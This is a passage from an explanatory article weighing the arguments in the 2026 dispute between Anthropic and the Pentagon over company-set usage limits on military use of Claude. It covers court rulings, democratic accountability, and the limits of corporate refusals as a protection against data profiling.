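The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Michael argued the government, not individual firms, should have the final say over how it uses the technology. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts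 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to letting a supplier keep control over lawful uses when the military depends on it.

These arguments have force. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company's limits also don't necessarily protect privacy. Another supplier might refuse to let tax inspectors use its model on offshore accounts, and people who support Anthropic's refusal would probably object. The military needs to know in advance what its tools will do. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon phoned to ask when the need arose, which a commander in battle may be unable to do. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

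Anthropic replied that it was declining to sell something, not controlling the army. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon was entitled to choose other contractors, and offered to help it switch. In May the company's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The strength of that argument depends on how many suppliers there are. Claude was at first the only AI model available on classified networks, according to a *New York Times* report in the Miami Herald, so a refusal by Anthropic came fairly close to a veto in early 2026, though it no longer does.

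The argument from democracy also supports passing a law more than it supports the Pentagon's contract terms. Congress has never voted to let the military profile Americans with bought data, and the House voted in 2024 to ban such purchases. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write these rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but said the lack of clear rules had created distrust between government and industry.

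A company also has to be able to bear the consequences of refusing. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon can choose its AI suppliers, but held that it couldn't impose sweeping penalties on a supplier for its criticism. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that rejects an essential contract term can also lose its business with other Pentagon contractors. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting it.

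### What a refusal can achieve without a law

Anthropic's refusal made a private negotiation public, and days later OpenAI's contract mentioned commercially acquired data. Senator Wyden then wrote to Anthropic and three competitors asking whether they forbid government customers from using their models to analyse purchased location and browsing data. Without the dispute, few people outside the Pentagon would have known that it wanted to analyse such data with AI.

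One company's refusal can't stop the practice. Suppose eight developers could each do the work, and each is 80 percent likely to refuse, independently of the others. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so the agency will probably find a supplier. In practice that chance is lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to whoever accepts it.

The contracts also cover only the customer that signs them. OpenAI's March clauses bind the Pentagon, but ICE, CBP and the FBI, which have bought most of the data in the earlier cases, have their own suppliers and terms. People whose data goes into the model generally can't enforce these contracts because they aren't parties to them. If Ana's benefits agency broke a developer's rule against profiling, the developer could cancel the agency's account, but Ana would still have to appeal to get her benefit back.
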